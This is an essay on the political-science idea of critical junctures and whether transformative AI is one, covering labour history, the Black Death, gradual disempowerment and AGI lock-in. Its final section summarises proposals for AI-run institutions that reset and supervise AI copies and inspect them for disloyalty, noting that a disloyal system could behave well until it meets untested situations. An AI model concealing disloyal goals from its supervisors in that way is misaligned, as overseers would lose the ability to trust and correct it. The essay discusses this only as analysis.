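# Critical junctures and transformative AI

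## What a critical juncture is

In political science, a critical juncture is a period when an institution is open to change and what happens has consequences that last much longer than the period itself. Scholars use the idea to explain why countries with similar problems ended up with different party systems, welfare states or forms of government. They attribute the differences to a few years of upheaval, sometimes generations earlier. Seymour Martin Lipset and Stein Rokkan started the tradition in 1967, when they traced the party systems of Western Europe to three "crucial junctures" in each nation's history. Scholars still disagree about the exact definition.

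In this literature, an institution is a durable set of rules, organisations and relations that shapes what people can do, such as a party system, a court or a treaty regime. *Critical Junctures*, Capoccia's survey of the field, also applies the word to public policies and whole political regimes. Path dependence is the tendency of early events to narrow later options, so that reversal becomes steadily harder. If a country has run its health care through private insurers for fifty years, its doctors, employers and tax rules all depend on them, and a public system would be harder to introduce now than at the start.

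Many writers on AI governance claim that transformative AI is a critical juncture or will create one. By transformative AI they mean AI whose effects on society are comparable to or larger than those of the industrial revolution. Some of them have in mind artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do all tasks at least as well and as cheaply as a person. The concept of a critical juncture grew out of much older history, chiefly that of trade unions and political parties.

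### Labour and the state in Latin America

Ruth Berins Collier and David Collier made the critical juncture a standard tool with *Shaping the Political Arena* (1991), which compares eight Latin American countries, including Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Mexico and Peru. Its opening chapter, *Critical Junctures and Historical Legacies*, defines critical junctures as periods of significant change that typically take a different form in each country and are hypothesised to leave different legacies. The juncture they study is the "incorporation period", when the state first made a sustained and at least partly successful attempt to support and shape an organised labour movement. Governments legalised unions, set up industrial relations systems to structure their activity, and fixed the terms of their dealings with political parties. This took between nine and twenty-three years, depending on the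 country.

David Collier later worked with Gerardo Munck to turn the argument into a general sequence, set out in *Building Blocks and Methodological Challenges* (Collier and Munck 2017). The sequence begins with antecedent conditions, the features of a society that exist before the juncture and shape the available options. In Latin America, an important condition was rural elites' control over agricultural labour, together with their influence within the state. That control was weakening in some countries, where peasants were mobilising, but remained strong in others.

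A shock follows, or a social division deep enough to have the same effect. Here it was class conflict in the cities and the export enclaves, where workers formed radical organisations and in several countries launched insurrectional strikes. Politicians began to argue about the "social question" of how to deal with these organised workers.

The incorporation period was the response, and it differed sharply between countries. Some authoritarian governments used it to control labour and keep it out of politics. Under more democratic regimes, parties mobilised workers behind a progressive programme. These countries also differed among themselves in whether the party was traditional or populist and in the peasantry's role.

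The last stage is the legacy, the self-perpetuating institutional result of a juncture. It rarely formed at once. A government that had moved left and mobilised workers might provoke a conservative reaction, then a partial return to the centre-left, before a lasting connection settled between unions, parties and the type of regime. In some countries the unions were tied to parties of the centre, in others to parties of the left. Some of those parties had a majority and could govern, while others could not win or were blocked by their opponents. Collier and Munck describe the resulting party systems as integrative, stalemated or polarised among many parties. Collier and Chambers-Ju (2012) read the 1991 book as an account of how the party system and the set of organisations through which ordinary people pursued their interests took shape together during incorporation.

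A legacy in this sense can be a lasting pattern of instability. Argentine politics was chronically unstable from the 1950s to the 1970s, and Collier and Munck count this instability as a stable legacy of the Perón years because the same structured conflict kept producing it.

They also distinguish a legacy from the effect of a "constant cause", one that continues to operate. Workers in isolated mines and oilfields tended to strike often. If a country had many such workers in both 1920 and 1960, its unions might be militant more because of where their members worked than because of anything the state did during incorporation. Anyone who claims a critical juncture has to rule out such explanations, since continuity alone is weak evidence that a past event still has an effect.

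Two rules follow from the sequence. The first is to distinguish the shock from the juncture. Following the political scientist Sidney Tarrow, Collier and Munck treat the attack of 11 September 2001 on the United States as a shock and place the critical juncture in the changes to the American legal system that followed, so the proper phrase is the "post-9/11 critical juncture". The distinction matters in practice because many shocks don't lead to a critical juncture. The Great Depression, for example, was dramatic but did not directly contribute to the political dynamics that the Colliers describe.

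The other rule, "no legacy, no critical juncture," is stricter. An upheaval that leaves no durable institution falls outside the concept, even if it is a great transformation. This keeps people from applying the label to every crisis. A drawback is that nobody can confirm a critical juncture until enough time has passed to see whether the legacy lasts.

It is less clear how firmly a legacy must hold. The terms "freezing" and "lock-in" suggest near certainty, but Collier and Munck pass on a caution from Thad Dunning and Stanley Lieberson. An institution that has to reproduce itself step by step can be unlikely to survive many steps, even if its chance of surviving each one is high. With a 95 per cent chance at each step, its chance of surviving twenty is about 36 per cent.

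### Contingency as the defining feature

The Colliers identified critical junctures by change and its legacy, and left open how much freedom people had to choose at the time. *The Study of Critical Junctures* (2007), by the political scientists Capoccia and Kelemen, made that freedom central. It defines a critical juncture as a fairly short period in which the choices of the people involved are much more likely to affect the outcome under study than they are before or after. Constraints on action loosen during this period, then tighten again and make those choices hard to reverse.

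The defining feature of a critical juncture is contingency, meaning that more than one outcome was possible and actors' choices decided between them. Earlier conditions still limit the options, so contingency in this sense differs from randomness. The historian's job is to find out who the key decision-makers were, which alternatives they seriously considered, how close they came to choosing one, and what would probably have followed. Capoccia and Kelemen accept only counterfactuals that the historical record can support, such as the adoption of a policy that a cabinet debated and narrowly rejected. This excludes policies that nobody thought of at the time.

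They set four requirements for using the term. One is that the claim must name the institution concerned, because a period can be critical for a country's party system and leave its courts or its regime unaffected. Calling a war or a revolution "a critical juncture" is incomplete without saying what it was critical for.

The juncture must also be short relative to its effects. A decade may count as a juncture for an outcome a century later, but hardly for one that arrives the following year. The longer a period of openness lasts, the more likely it is that old constraints return or new ones form, after which actors no longer choose freely. Capoccia and Kelemen raise this problem with the Colliers' incorporation periods, which lasted nine to twenty-three years, and suggest that a different model of change may suit very long episodes better. They also exclude tipping points, where pressure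 builds for decades and finally crosses a threshold. In those cases the outcome has been growing more likely all along, and there is no brief interval in which a decision matters unusually much.

A near miss, in which change was possible and seriously considered but the old arrangement survived, should also count as a critical juncture. If the outcome was really open, then restoring the old arrangement must have been one of the possibilities. Researchers also need near misses for comparison, because they cannot tell what made the difference if they study only crises that ended in change. In his work on Europe between the wars, Capoccia compares democracies that collapsed with democracies that came through similar crises, so he can ask which decisions saved the survivors.

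The two definitions conflict over near misses. Collier and Munck require a major episode of institutional innovation, which a near miss lacks. The restored institution could count as the legacy, but without close study it may look the same as one that was never in danger. Capoccia and Kelemen's definition includes near misses but requires more evidence, because researchers must show that a change that did not happen nearly did.

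Finally, Capoccia and Kelemen want researchers to look at powerful actors, because some people's decisions matter far more than others' when institutions are in flux. Political scientists borrowed much of their thinking about path dependence from economics, where the standard examples involve many small accidents. The economist Brian Arthur imagined an island where cars have just been introduced. Drivers pick a side of the road more or less at random until one side gets ahead, and then everyone joins it. Capoccia and Kelemen respond with the actual history. Paris introduced an official keep-right rule in 1794, and Napoleon's conquests spread it to Belgium, the Netherlands, Germany, Poland and much of the rest of the continent.

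### January 1933 and Article 177

Capoccia and Kelemen's clearest case is Germany in January 1933. Hitler became chancellor at the end of that month, and his regime lasted twelve years. They rely on *Hitler's Thirty Days to Power*, in which the historian Henry Ashby Turner follows the decisions of barely a dozen men. Turner holds that a return to full democracy was already out of reach, but that a military regime was still possible. The army could have kept order and pushed the Nazis to the margins, many officers were hostile to Hitler, and the Nazi party was losing votes. Turner concluded from the documents that the men involved were free to follow their own inclinations and were not steered by hidden interests.

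A period can be a critical juncture even when the range of options is narrow. In January 1933, on Turner's account, Germany's choice was between two kinds of dictatorship. If the institution in question were German democracy, the critical juncture would have to be earlier.

Their other case compares possible critical junctures, and is more useful for deciding between rival candidates. Over five decades, the treaties of what is now the European Union came to work much like a constitution. One possible turning point is Article 177 of the Treaty of Rome, the founding treaty that came into force in 1958. It lets national courts hearing cases on European law ask the European Court of Justice how to interpret that law. Another candidate is the court's two rulings in 1963 and 1964 that European law gives individuals rights they can use in national courts and takes precedence over national law.

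Capoccia and Kelemen pick the article as the critical juncture, though most people would pick the rulings, which are famous and which the later system could not have done without. The article might easily have been left out, since a low-level German customs official suggested it and the governments that signed the treaty did not foresee its effects. Once in place, it became self-reinforcing. References from national courts gave the European court a stream of cases and a growing body of precedent, national judges gained an ally in their domestic disputes, and litigants found a new way to challenge policies at home.

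The rulings, by contrast, took hold gradually. National courts and governments did not fully accept the doctrines until 1979, so the supposed juncture would have to last sixteen years. The court also had a continuing interest in extending its authority and a steady supply of cases in which to do it. If it had not announced the doctrines in 1963 and 1964, it might well have done so later. A step can therefore be necessary to an outcome even if the outcome was not in doubt when the step was taken.

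The argument is persuasive about the rulings, but it fits less well with the advice to concentrate on powerful actors. A minor official thought of the clause, and the powerful people who approved it did not know what they were approving. Perhaps it was still governments' signatures that gave the clause its force. Either way, the people who make the decisive choice in a critical juncture may see it as a technicality.

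### A score for criticalness

To compare candidates more exactly, Capoccia and Kelemen propose a formula:

CJ = [(P1 − P0) / (1 − ln P1)] × ln(T1 / T0)

CJ is a juncture's criticalness score for one particular outcome. P0 is the lowest probability of that outcome just before or during the juncture, and P1 is its probability afterwards. T0 is the length of the juncture, and T1 is the time from its end to the outcome, in the same units. The symbol ln stands for the natural logarithm.

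The fraction in square brackets measures how much the juncture raised the probability and how close to 1 the probability then was. When P1 is 1, its logarithm is zero and the denominator is 1, so the rise counts in full. When P1 is lower, the denominator is larger and the score is smaller. The other factor, temporal leverage, is the logarithm of the ratio of the path's length to the juncture's length. The logarithm is used so that events in the remote past do not score highest merely because they are remote.

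Suppose decisions in a single year raise the probability of an outcome from 0.1 to 0.6, and the outcome arrives 20 years later. The rise is 0.5 and the denominator is about 1.51, so the fraction is about 0.33. The logarithm of 20 is about 3.0, so the score is about 0.99. Now suppose decisions on a single day raise the probability from 0.9 to 0.95, and the outcome arrives two days later. The fraction is just under 0.05 and the logarithm of 2 is about 0.69, so the score is about 0.03. The decisions in the second case score lower because they changed the probability much less, even though they were closer to the outcome and left it more likely.

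If the first juncture lasted ten years instead of one, with everything else the same, its score would fall from 0.99 to about 0.23. If it lasted 20 years, as long as the path that followed, the score would be zero however much the probabilities changed. The formula also counts near misses, which is why P0 is the lowest probability before or during the juncture. An old regime may look secure, come close to falling in a crisis and then recover, and the score measures the recovery from that low point.

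Capoccia and Kelemen advise against calculating the score for real cases, since nobody can assign precise probabilities to historical alternatives. They offer it as a heuristic for making explicit what historians already do when they argue that one turning point mattered more than another. Used this way, it at least shows whether two people disagree about how likely the outcome was beforehand, how secure it was afterwards, or when the juncture began and ended.

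### How much do choices explain?

In *What is a Critical Juncture?* (2009), Hillel Soifer argues that accounts of this kind conflate permissive conditions, which loosen the constraints on change, with productive conditions, which then determine which change occurs. In the German case, the social and political crisis would be permissive because it made a new regime possible, and the manoeuvres of January 1933 would be productive because they determined which one. Soifer adds that the resulting differences between cases last only if they are reinforced after the juncture closes.

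Separating the loosening of constraints from the productive conditions helps explain cases in which nothing happens. Constraints may loosen while nobody has a workable proposal, or a strong reform movement may face constraints that have not loosened. Soifer's scheme does not require the productive conditions to be free choices, and in later work he called himself "agnostic" about the relative weight of choice and structure.

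In 2010, Dan Slater and Erica Simmons argued for the importance of structure, especially what they called critical antecedents, which are differences between countries that exist before a common shock and combine with people's actions during the juncture to produce different results. If two countries go through the same crisis and come out with different institutions, the main cause may be how they differed beforehand, which a close study of cabinet meetings during the crisis would miss. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson similarly argue that a shared shock magnifies small existing differences between societies. The Colliers' evidence also gives this view some support. The hold of rural elites before incorporation matched, to a substantial degree, the form that incorporation later took, though the Colliers did not claim that one determined the other.

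Slater and Simmons also had a practical reason to emphasize structural conditions, which recur across countries and lend themselves to general theories in a way that the choices of particular leaders do not. That is a sound reason to examine structure first, but it does not show that structure caused the outcome.

Capoccia collects cases in which background conditions did not fully determine the outcome. Demand for parliamentary reform had existed in Britain since the middle of the eighteenth century, rising and falling with the economy, but the Reform Act came only in 1832. Thomas Ertman attributes the timing to decisions that a few politicians, above all Peel and Wellington, made in the years around it. Stathis Kalyvas found that Europe's Christian parties were an unintended result of moves that the Catholic Church and conservative politicians made against anticlerical liberals. Neither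 the Church nor the conservatives wanted such parties. No such party emerged in France, although the background conditions were right.

A few well-chosen cases cannot show how often choice prevails, and defenders of the concept no longer try to settle the question by definition. Collier and Munck (2022), in *Tradition and Innovation in Critical Juncture Research*, treat the degree of contingency as something that varies between junctures and that research has to establish for each one. In the same volume, Rachel Beatty Riedl and Kenneth Roberts name the two ends of the range. Contingent choice explains more of the outcome in a "generative" juncture, while antecedent conditions explain more in an "activating" one, which triggers their effects. Evidence for choice includes countries that entered a crisis alike and left it different, and records of alternatives that nearly won. Where countries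 already differed before the crisis and their outcomes closely follow those differences, the decisions made during it probably mattered less.

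## Small differences, increasing returns and the direction of AI

Writers on AI have also borrowed a looser version of the critical juncture from *Why Nations Fail* (2012), where Acemoglu and Robinson use it to explain why some countries grow rich and others stay poor. They attribute the difference to institutions. Inclusive institutions protect property, let most people take part in the economy and spread political power widely, under a state strong enough to keep order. Extractive institutions let a small group take wealth from everyone else.

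Differences between societies begin small. Every society has conflicts over income and power, and their outcomes depend partly on particular people and on luck, so two similar societies slowly grow apart. Acemoglu and Robinson call this institutional drift, after the genetic drift of isolated populations. It has no set direction, and as they note in their closing chapter, *Understanding Prosperity and Poverty*, a difference can open, close and open again over the centuries. For most of that time it may matter little. When a shock hits both societies, each responds according to its own balance of power, and the gap widens. The winners write economic rules in their own favour, and the wealth they gain helps them stay in power.

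### The Black Death in east and west

The plague reached the port of Tana, at the mouth of the Don, in 1346 and killed about half the people wherever it spread. European peasants at the time owed their lords fines and unpaid labour and could not leave the land. With so few workers alive, they could bargain. At Eynsham Abbey in England, barely two tenants remained in 1349. They told the abbot they would leave unless he made a new agreement with them, and he did.

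The English government tried to stop this with the Statute of Labourers of 1351, which fixed wages at pre-plague levels and threatened workers with prison if they left an employer without permission. The rebels lost the Peasants' Revolt of 1381, but nobody tried to enforce the statute again. Labour services dwindled and wages rose.

Labour was just as scarce in eastern Europe, and the lords there had the same reason to hold wages down. They were slightly better organised than western lords and held larger, more consolidated estates, while the towns were smaller and weaker. After the plague, the lords took over more land. After 1500, when western cities began to buy eastern grain, the lords also demanded more labour from their workers. This was the Second Serfdom, which was harsher than the first. Workers in Mecklenburg owed a few days of unpaid work a year in 1500, one day a week by 1550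 and three days a week by 1600.

These dates leave some doubt about how much the plague explains. At Korczyn in Poland, lords still paid for all the work done for them in 1533, nearly two centuries after the Black Death, but by 1600 almost half of it was unpaid. Forced labour grew along with grain exports, so the grain trade could explain much of what Acemoglu and Robinson attribute to the plague. They do treat the expansion of world trade after 1600 as a separate critical juncture. In England it enriched merchants who had few links to the Crown and who later helped to limit royal power, while in France and Spain the monarchs controlled the trade and grew stronger from it.

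Acemoglu and Robinson treat the shock that upsets the balance of power as the critical juncture. Capoccia and Kelemen would look for a short period in which a decision could have gone either way, and the story of the plague hardly contains one. Most of the explanation lies in how the two halves of Europe already differed.

Acemoglu and Robinson insist that the outcome was contingent, and their best example is the Spanish Armada of 1588. Bad weather and the mistakes of a commander appointed at the last minute gave England an unlikely victory, without which its merchants could not have profited from the Atlantic. But the victory was mostly luck, and it came before the juncture it made possible. They accept that a theory built on small differences and chance can predict little. For example, nobody in 1300 could have known that the size of eastern estates would matter so much.

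### The quarrel over the evidence

The statistical case for their wider theory rests heavily on a 2001 paper they wrote with the economist Simon Johnson. They argued that Europeans settled and brought good institutions where few of them died of disease, and set up extractive institutions elsewhere. They also argued that both kinds persisted, so historical death rates could help isolate the effect of institutions on wealth. In 2012 David Albouy objected that the paper had used death rates from other countries for 36 of its 64 countries. When he dropped those 36 and adjusted for the kinds of people the records covered, most of his estimates no longer showed a significant link between death rates and institutions. Johnson and his co-authors replied that a single outlier, Gambia, drove his result.

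For *Seeking Scientific Consensus*, Buchner, Rose and colleagues (2026) asked 352 experts about the dispute. About 38 per cent leaned towards Acemoglu and his co-authors and 51 per cent towards Albouy, though agreement that institutions matter for development was very high.

*The Economist* took up the criticism in August 2026, mocking "critical junctures" and "institutional drift" with the words "whatever that means" (quoted in Mindel, 2026, *Extraordinary Machine*). It also repeated the economist Tyler Cowen's objection that every institutional change in the book seems to come from an earlier one, without end. A reply from Project Syndicate, reprinted in the Dhaka Courier, accused the magazine of attacking Acemoglu's scholarship to weaken his influence on AI policy. Even if that is true, it does not answer the criticism. Noah Smith, an economics blogger whom the magazine had quoted against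 Acemoglu, called the book's empirical foundations fairly shaky but denied that anyone had discredited its author.

The Black Death account compares two regions, so it is suggestive at best. It doesn't depend on the 2001 data, but the dispute over the death rates in that data removes some of the independent support for the claim that early institutions last for centuries.

### Why early steps count for more

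An outcome can also last without an elite to guard it. Brian Arthur, who imagined the island of new drivers, studied technologies that become more attractive as more people adopt them. Factory owners who have paid for machines want to keep using them, workers get better at what they already do, and customers prefer equipment compatible with their neighbours'. These are increasing returns, where each step along a path increases the benefit of staying on it.

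An urn shows why the order of events then matters. It starts with one red ball and one blue one, and someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and returns it with another of the same colour. A red first draw raises the red share from 1/2 to 2/3, and a blue one lowers it to 1/3. If the urn starts with fifty of each colour instead, a red first draw raises the red share only to 51/101, or about 0.505. The early advantage also tends to last. After a red first draw, red has a 75 per cent chance of holding the majority in the long run in the small urn, but only about a 54 per cent chance in the urn of 100.

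The urn usually settles at a mixture of colours. One colour takes over only if the majority colour gets more than its share of new draws, as in Arthur's cases where one technology drives out the others.

Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, argued that increasing returns are common in politics. Sunlight Foundation's *Positive Feedback in the Political* (2008) lists the four reasons he gave. First, political goals require collective action, and joining a party or a union is worth little unless others join, so people stay with organisations that already have members. Second, politics has many institutions, and people arrange their lives around binding rules. Third, those who hold authority can use it to increase their advantage over rivals, which is the feedback that Acemoglu and Robinson describe. Fourth, politics is complex and opaque, so voters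 may never learn which policy failed them, whereas a firm that makes a bad product sees its sales fall.

The idea of path dependence is easy to overuse. Page (2006) complained in *Path Dependence* that the term was being applied to almost any process in which someone could claim to find increasing returns.

Capoccia and Kelemen's point about powerful actors applies to the urn as well, since such an actor can add many red balls at once. This describes the eastern lords well but not England, where many separate bargains like the one at Eynsham defeated the law that the Crown and the landowners had passed to set the path.

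Most societies are more like the urn of 100 than the urn of two. Their institutions have so much history behind them that one more event barely changes them, which is why Acemoglu and Robinson need a shock to explain change. Among the institutions that matter for AI, labour law and taxation have a long history, but rules for commerce between AI agents have almost none, so early decisions about the agents should have more effect.

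### The direction of technology

Unlike the plague, AI develops in directions that companies and governments choose. In *Power and Progress* (2023), Acemoglu and Johnson trace a thousand years of conflict over the direction of technology. Better farming methods in the Middle Ages enriched lords and left peasants worse off. Twentieth-century inventions raised living standards widely because unions, governments and schools helped spread the gains. *The Economist* objected that the book plays down how much richer technology has made the average person since pre-industrial times.

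In Conversations with Tyler's *Daron Acemoglu on Liberalism, Automation, and the Educated Elite* (2026), Acemoglu explained that automation moves tasks from workers to machines and so lowers labour's share of income. Other technologies create new tasks that displaced workers can move into. When Japanese and South Korean carmakers introduced robots, they redesigned jobs to include many new tasks, but American firms did not. Acemoglu fears that AI developers will put nearly all their effort into automation.

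Cowen, who was interviewing Acemoglu, objected that American wages are high after two centuries of automation, and that labour's share of income has fallen only from 62 to 60 per cent if one counts pay in shares. Acemoglu answered that new tasks had produced much of the wage growth, and that wages fell where robots spread quickly. Total wages combine the effects of automation and of technology that creates new tasks, so they cannot settle this disagreement.

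He has since applied the vocabulary of *Why Nations Fail* to the AI industry. He told Fortune (June 2026) that the largest AI companies fit the extractive type almost perfectly, with concentrated ownership, influence over their regulators and a business built on taking data and attention. Yet he expects AI to affect work slowly. In his July 2026 essay *Will AI Replace Workers? Not If We Build It Right* (translated on the Chinese site Huxiu, 2026), he stands by an estimate from two years earlier that AI would replace no more than 5 per cent of human work within ten years.

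The 5 per cent figure is the product of two guesses. He expected that by the end of the 2020s AI would be able to automate simple office and cognitive tasks, which make up about 20 per cent of the work in the American economy. Judging by earlier technologies such as electricity and computers, he then assumed that employers would automate about a quarter of that work within the decade.

The first guess now looks too low. Acemoglu concedes that models have improved far faster than he expected. METR, a group that measures what AI systems can do, found that the length of the software tasks these systems can complete was doubling every seven months, or increasing roughly elevenfold in two years.

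His second guess has been more accurate so far. He told Fortune in August 2026 that there was little evidence of wide adoption outside coding, and that employment in customer service and manufacturing had barely changed. But if AI can do more than a fifth of all work, it will replace less than 5 per cent of work only if employers adopt it more slowly than he first assumed. At his original rate of adoption, an AI able to do half of all work would replace about 12 per cent of it.

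The forecast also bears on whether AI is a critical juncture as he defines the term. The Black Death removed half the workforce in a few years. A technology that replaces one job in twenty over a decade would disturb the balance between employers and workers far less.

### A shock or a juncture?

In *Will AI Produce the Next Great Divergence?*, Nagar and Eaves (2026) apply the argument of *Why Nations Fail* to AI. They say AI "will certainly present another critical juncture" if models keep improving at their recent rate, and give four reasons to expect institutions around the world to diverge.

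AI affects many sectors in different ways, and each country will adapt the sectors it cares about most. AI also changes faster than law, so countries respond to it with the rules they already have. Nagar and Eaves cite a 2024 study in which American social media platforms removed deepfakes that people reported as copyright infringement and left up those reported as privacy violations, because specific laws covered only copyright infringement. China had issued rules on deepfakes in 2022, though it often applied them poorly.

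Access to AI is very unequal. The United States and China have over 80 per cent of the world's AI supercomputing performance, while 2.2 billion people have no internet. Governments also disagree about what AI is. The United Arab Emirates appointed the first AI minister because it hopes to industrialise with AI. Britain set up an institute to test models because it worries about severe harms. Nagar and Eaves expect countries to diverge most if AI advances quickly and stays concentrated in a few of them, and much less if it advances slowly and spreads fast.

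All this makes a fair case that AI is a shock that countries will meet differently. But by Collier and Munck's rules, a shock is a critical juncture only if it leaves a lasting legacy. A ministry or a testing institute is easy to close, so neither is necessarily a lasting legacy. In the deepfake example, old law continued to apply, which is close to the opposite of an institution opening up to change. Unequal access to chips may well keep countries apart for decades, but the continuing shortage would be a constant cause, so explaining the result would not require a decisive moment in the 2020s.

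After the plague, English lords tried to cap workers' pay with a statute and the threat of prison, but they failed because the workers had enough power to resist. Nagar and Eaves leave out this important attempt when they write that eastern lords capped pay and western lords did not. Like the English statute, a country's plans for AI may be a poor guide to where it ends up. It matters more whether AI changes who has the power to enforce a plan.

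Myerson (2026), in *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, divides jobs into two groups that the covid-19 pandemic made visible. "Networkers" could work from home because they take in information, judge it and send out more, often to guide decisions in large organisations. "Caretakers" had to look after people and things on site. Motors replaced muscle, and the telegraph and its successors made human judgement more useful over long distances, so demand for networkers rose greatly in the twentieth century. Myerson thinks the large, literate middle class they formed may have helped democracy to spread.

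AI can in principle do any job that a person does through the internet. He argues that it could push people back into local work and leave fewer people in charge of larger organisations. He warns that this concentration of power could undermine vital political institutions unless societies strengthen their local foundations.

Myerson's argument is closer to the original one than a list of differences between countries, because it names a group that would lose bargaining power. The plague had the opposite effect on workers' bargaining power, because it made them scarce. The weak point is the link between office work and democracy, which Myerson offers only as a possibility. He calls all current predictions about AI's social effects informed speculation.

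### Change without a juncture

Some political scientists doubt that lasting change needs a critical juncture. Wolfgang Streeck and Kathleen Thelen, in *Beyond Continuity* (2005), and James Mahoney and Thelen, in *Explaining Institutional Change* (2010), described institutions that became quite different without breaking down. In layering, reformers add new rules beside the old ones, such as private pensions next to a public scheme, and the additions gradually take over. In conversion, people use an existing rule for a purpose its makers did not intend.

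Policy drift, which is unrelated to Acemoglu and Robinson's institutional drift, happens when a rule stays the same while the world around it changes. A minimum wage set at a fixed amount of money buys less as prices rise, so its opponents can weaken it just by blocking increases.

Mahoney and Thelen expect layering or policy drift where defenders of an institution can block formal reform, and conversion where they cannot and the rules leave room for interpretation. The deepfake case involves both conversion and policy drift. Victims converted copyright law, which legislators wrote for authors and publishers, by using it to get fake images of themselves removed. Policy drift occurred in privacy law, which did not change as the technology developed.

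Two accounts of AI published in 2025 describe this kind of gradual change, though they disagree about where it leads. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. They argue that inventing new methods, turning them into products and adopting those products each have their own speed limit, and conclude that transformative effects will take decades. The history of electricity supports this timing. Acemoglu notes in his July essay that London and New York had central power stations by 1881, yet only about half of factories and homes used electricity by the 1920s. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people and organisations to stay in control, and they warn that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

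Jan Kulveit and colleagues reach a much darker conclusion in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that as AI systems outperform people in one field after another, employers need fewer workers, machines produce more of the culture, and the state depends less on its citizens. Institutions slowly stop serving people, and the process becomes effectively irreversible without anyone deciding on it. In Streeck and Thelen's terms, this would be policy drift on the scale of a whole society, with no critical juncture for a historian to identify.

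Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes the strongest reply to the second account. He objects that Kulveit and colleagues include the feedback that speeds up the process but omit the feedback that would slow it, above all organised resistance. People who lose work or status form movements, as the Luddites did in 1811 and Hollywood's writers in 2023, and many of those whom AI now threatens are skilled professionals who may organise more easily. Countries with different institutions would also take different paths, which makes a uniform worldwide decline unlikely. Jedlička thinks that the expectation of very powerful AI could alone set off an abrupt social break, a "social singularity", before the technology arrives. Even if AI develops slowly, it could therefore produce a short and open political crisis.

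He shows that conflict is likely, but not that it would change the outcome. He admits that the Luddites' direct impact was often short-lived. Present-day protests are too small to stop the spread of AI. Kulveit and colleagues also foresee a possible revolt, but assume that security forces equipped with AI would contain it.

The English rebels of 1381 also lost, but they still got much of what they wanted because the lords could not farm without them. People who resist AI would have the same advantage only as long as employers and governments need them. If Acemoglu's forecast is right, employers and governments will need nearly all of them for another decade, but in Kulveit's scenario that need gradually disappears.

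## Lock-in by AGI and the claim that the present is unusually influential

Other writers expect AI to change the world much faster than Acemoglu does, and they think a few years of decisions could settle the future for a very long time. The physicist Anthony Aguirre writes in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that "we now come to a critical juncture". He co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI. He cites forecasters who gave AGI, on some definition, a 50 per cent chance of arriving within two to five years. He wants governments to cap the computing power that anyone may use to train or run an AI system, so that companies cannot build AGI.

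MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, put less weight on stopping AGI and more on preparing for it. They expect AI that can replace human researchers to produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade. Human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year, while on their estimate AI's research effort would grow at least 25-fold a year. Once AI contributes as much research effort as humans do, total research would speed up enormously, but people would think no faster. If the past century had happened at ten times the speed, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. In such a decade, governments would have to decide who owns resources in space, what rights AI systems have and how to control new weapons, with little time to learn from mistakes.

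Both works argue that AGI will arrive soon and bring rapid change, that the people in charge during the transition will have real choices, and that the results will last. They conclude that the present is unusually important.

Narayanan and Kapoor object to the expected speed because people and organisations adopt new technology slowly. MacAskill and Moorhouse partly agree, expecting fast progress in mathematics and computer science but slower progress wherever researchers must wait for drug trials or build large machines. They reply that AI only has to automate research for the acceleration to begin. That seems right about the technology, but its political effects depend on users who adopt it more slowly. Will MacAskill, a philosopher at Oxford, told the podcast 80,000 Hours in 2025 that he expected governments to take up AI much more slowly than private companies. If armies and courts are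 among the last to adopt it, choices could stay open for longer than forecasts of AGI suggest.

### Why legacies wear out

The claim that the results will last is harder to reconcile with history. Dunning and Lieberson warned that an institution likely to survive each step may still be unlikely to survive many. To have an even chance of surviving 1,000 steps, it would need about a 99.93 per cent chance of surviving each one. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, it would need an annual risk of failure below about one in 1.4 million, which is far lower than any government has achieved.

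*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) examines why governments have failed to last. Foreigners invaded them, as the Spanish and their local allies invaded the Aztec empire when it was about a century old. Leaders aged and died, and their successors wanted something else. New technologies favoured new values, and soldiers or subjects rebelled. It argues that AGI could remove all of these causes.

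They define lock-in as an event after which far fewer long-run outcomes remain likely. Human extinction would be one example. They worry most about values, because everyone with power might come to hold values within a narrow range and would then almost certainly stay within it.

### How AGI could make an institution last

For an institution to last, the people who run it have to remember what it is for. A written constitution is an imperfect record of this, since its founders cannot foresee every case and later judges have to guess what they would have said. An AGI could discuss hard cases with the founders at length, and later officials could consult it.

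Extra copies would keep the record accurate. If each copy of a piece of data has an independent 1 per cent chance of corruption, a majority vote among three copies is wrong about once in 3,400 times, and among five copies about once in 100,000. Storing copies at distant sites protects against fires and earthquakes, which can destroy everything in one place.

Even if an AGI's mind is stored accurately, its goals may change as it learns, and an AGI that helps to run a country has to keep learning. *AGI and Lock-in* proposes keeping the original in reserve. For an important decision, the institution would start several fresh copies of the original, brief each one differently and let them discuss the matter. Other copies would supervise the systems that do the daily work, and the institution would often reset those systems to an earlier state. If some line of thought kept changing the systems'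 values, the institution could forbid it. A very cautious institution could end philosophy and technological progress altogether.

One weakness is that supervisors can test a system only in situations they can produce, so a disloyal system might behave well until it met a situation they could not produce. Finnveden and colleagues suggest watching systems closely whenever something unprecedented happens, and checking their internal computations for signs of disloyalty. The second method depends on progress in understanding AI systems, which they think is more likely than not if an institution spends enough on it.

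The institution must also defend itself. If it began with military and economic dominance, it could build more loyal AI systems than there are people and, if necessary, assign one to watch each person. English landowners lost to labourers because they could not farm without these workers, but a government whose officials and soldiers were loyal AI systems would not need its subjects' work, and its army would not change sides.

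Such lock-in requires more than AGI. Developers must also solve the alignment problem, which is how to make an AI system reliably pursue the goals they intend. And a large majority of the world's economic and military powers must agree to set up the institution and let it defend itself. Finnveden and colleagues call their arguments about storage and dominance solid, but are less sure they have thought of every way values could drift. They are especially confident that an institution could last for millions of years on Earth, because it could do so by stopping all change.

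They argue for "feasibility as opposed to likelihood". They describe what a united group of great powers could do with AGI, but say little about whether such a group will form or want to do it.

### Ten years, then twenty, then forty

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill argues that lasting effects are fairly likely as well as feasible. He is responding to the view that, extinction aside, the effects of today's actions will wash out over time. He says that constant change in the past is weak evidence of constant change in the future, just as a roulette ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but always comes to rest.

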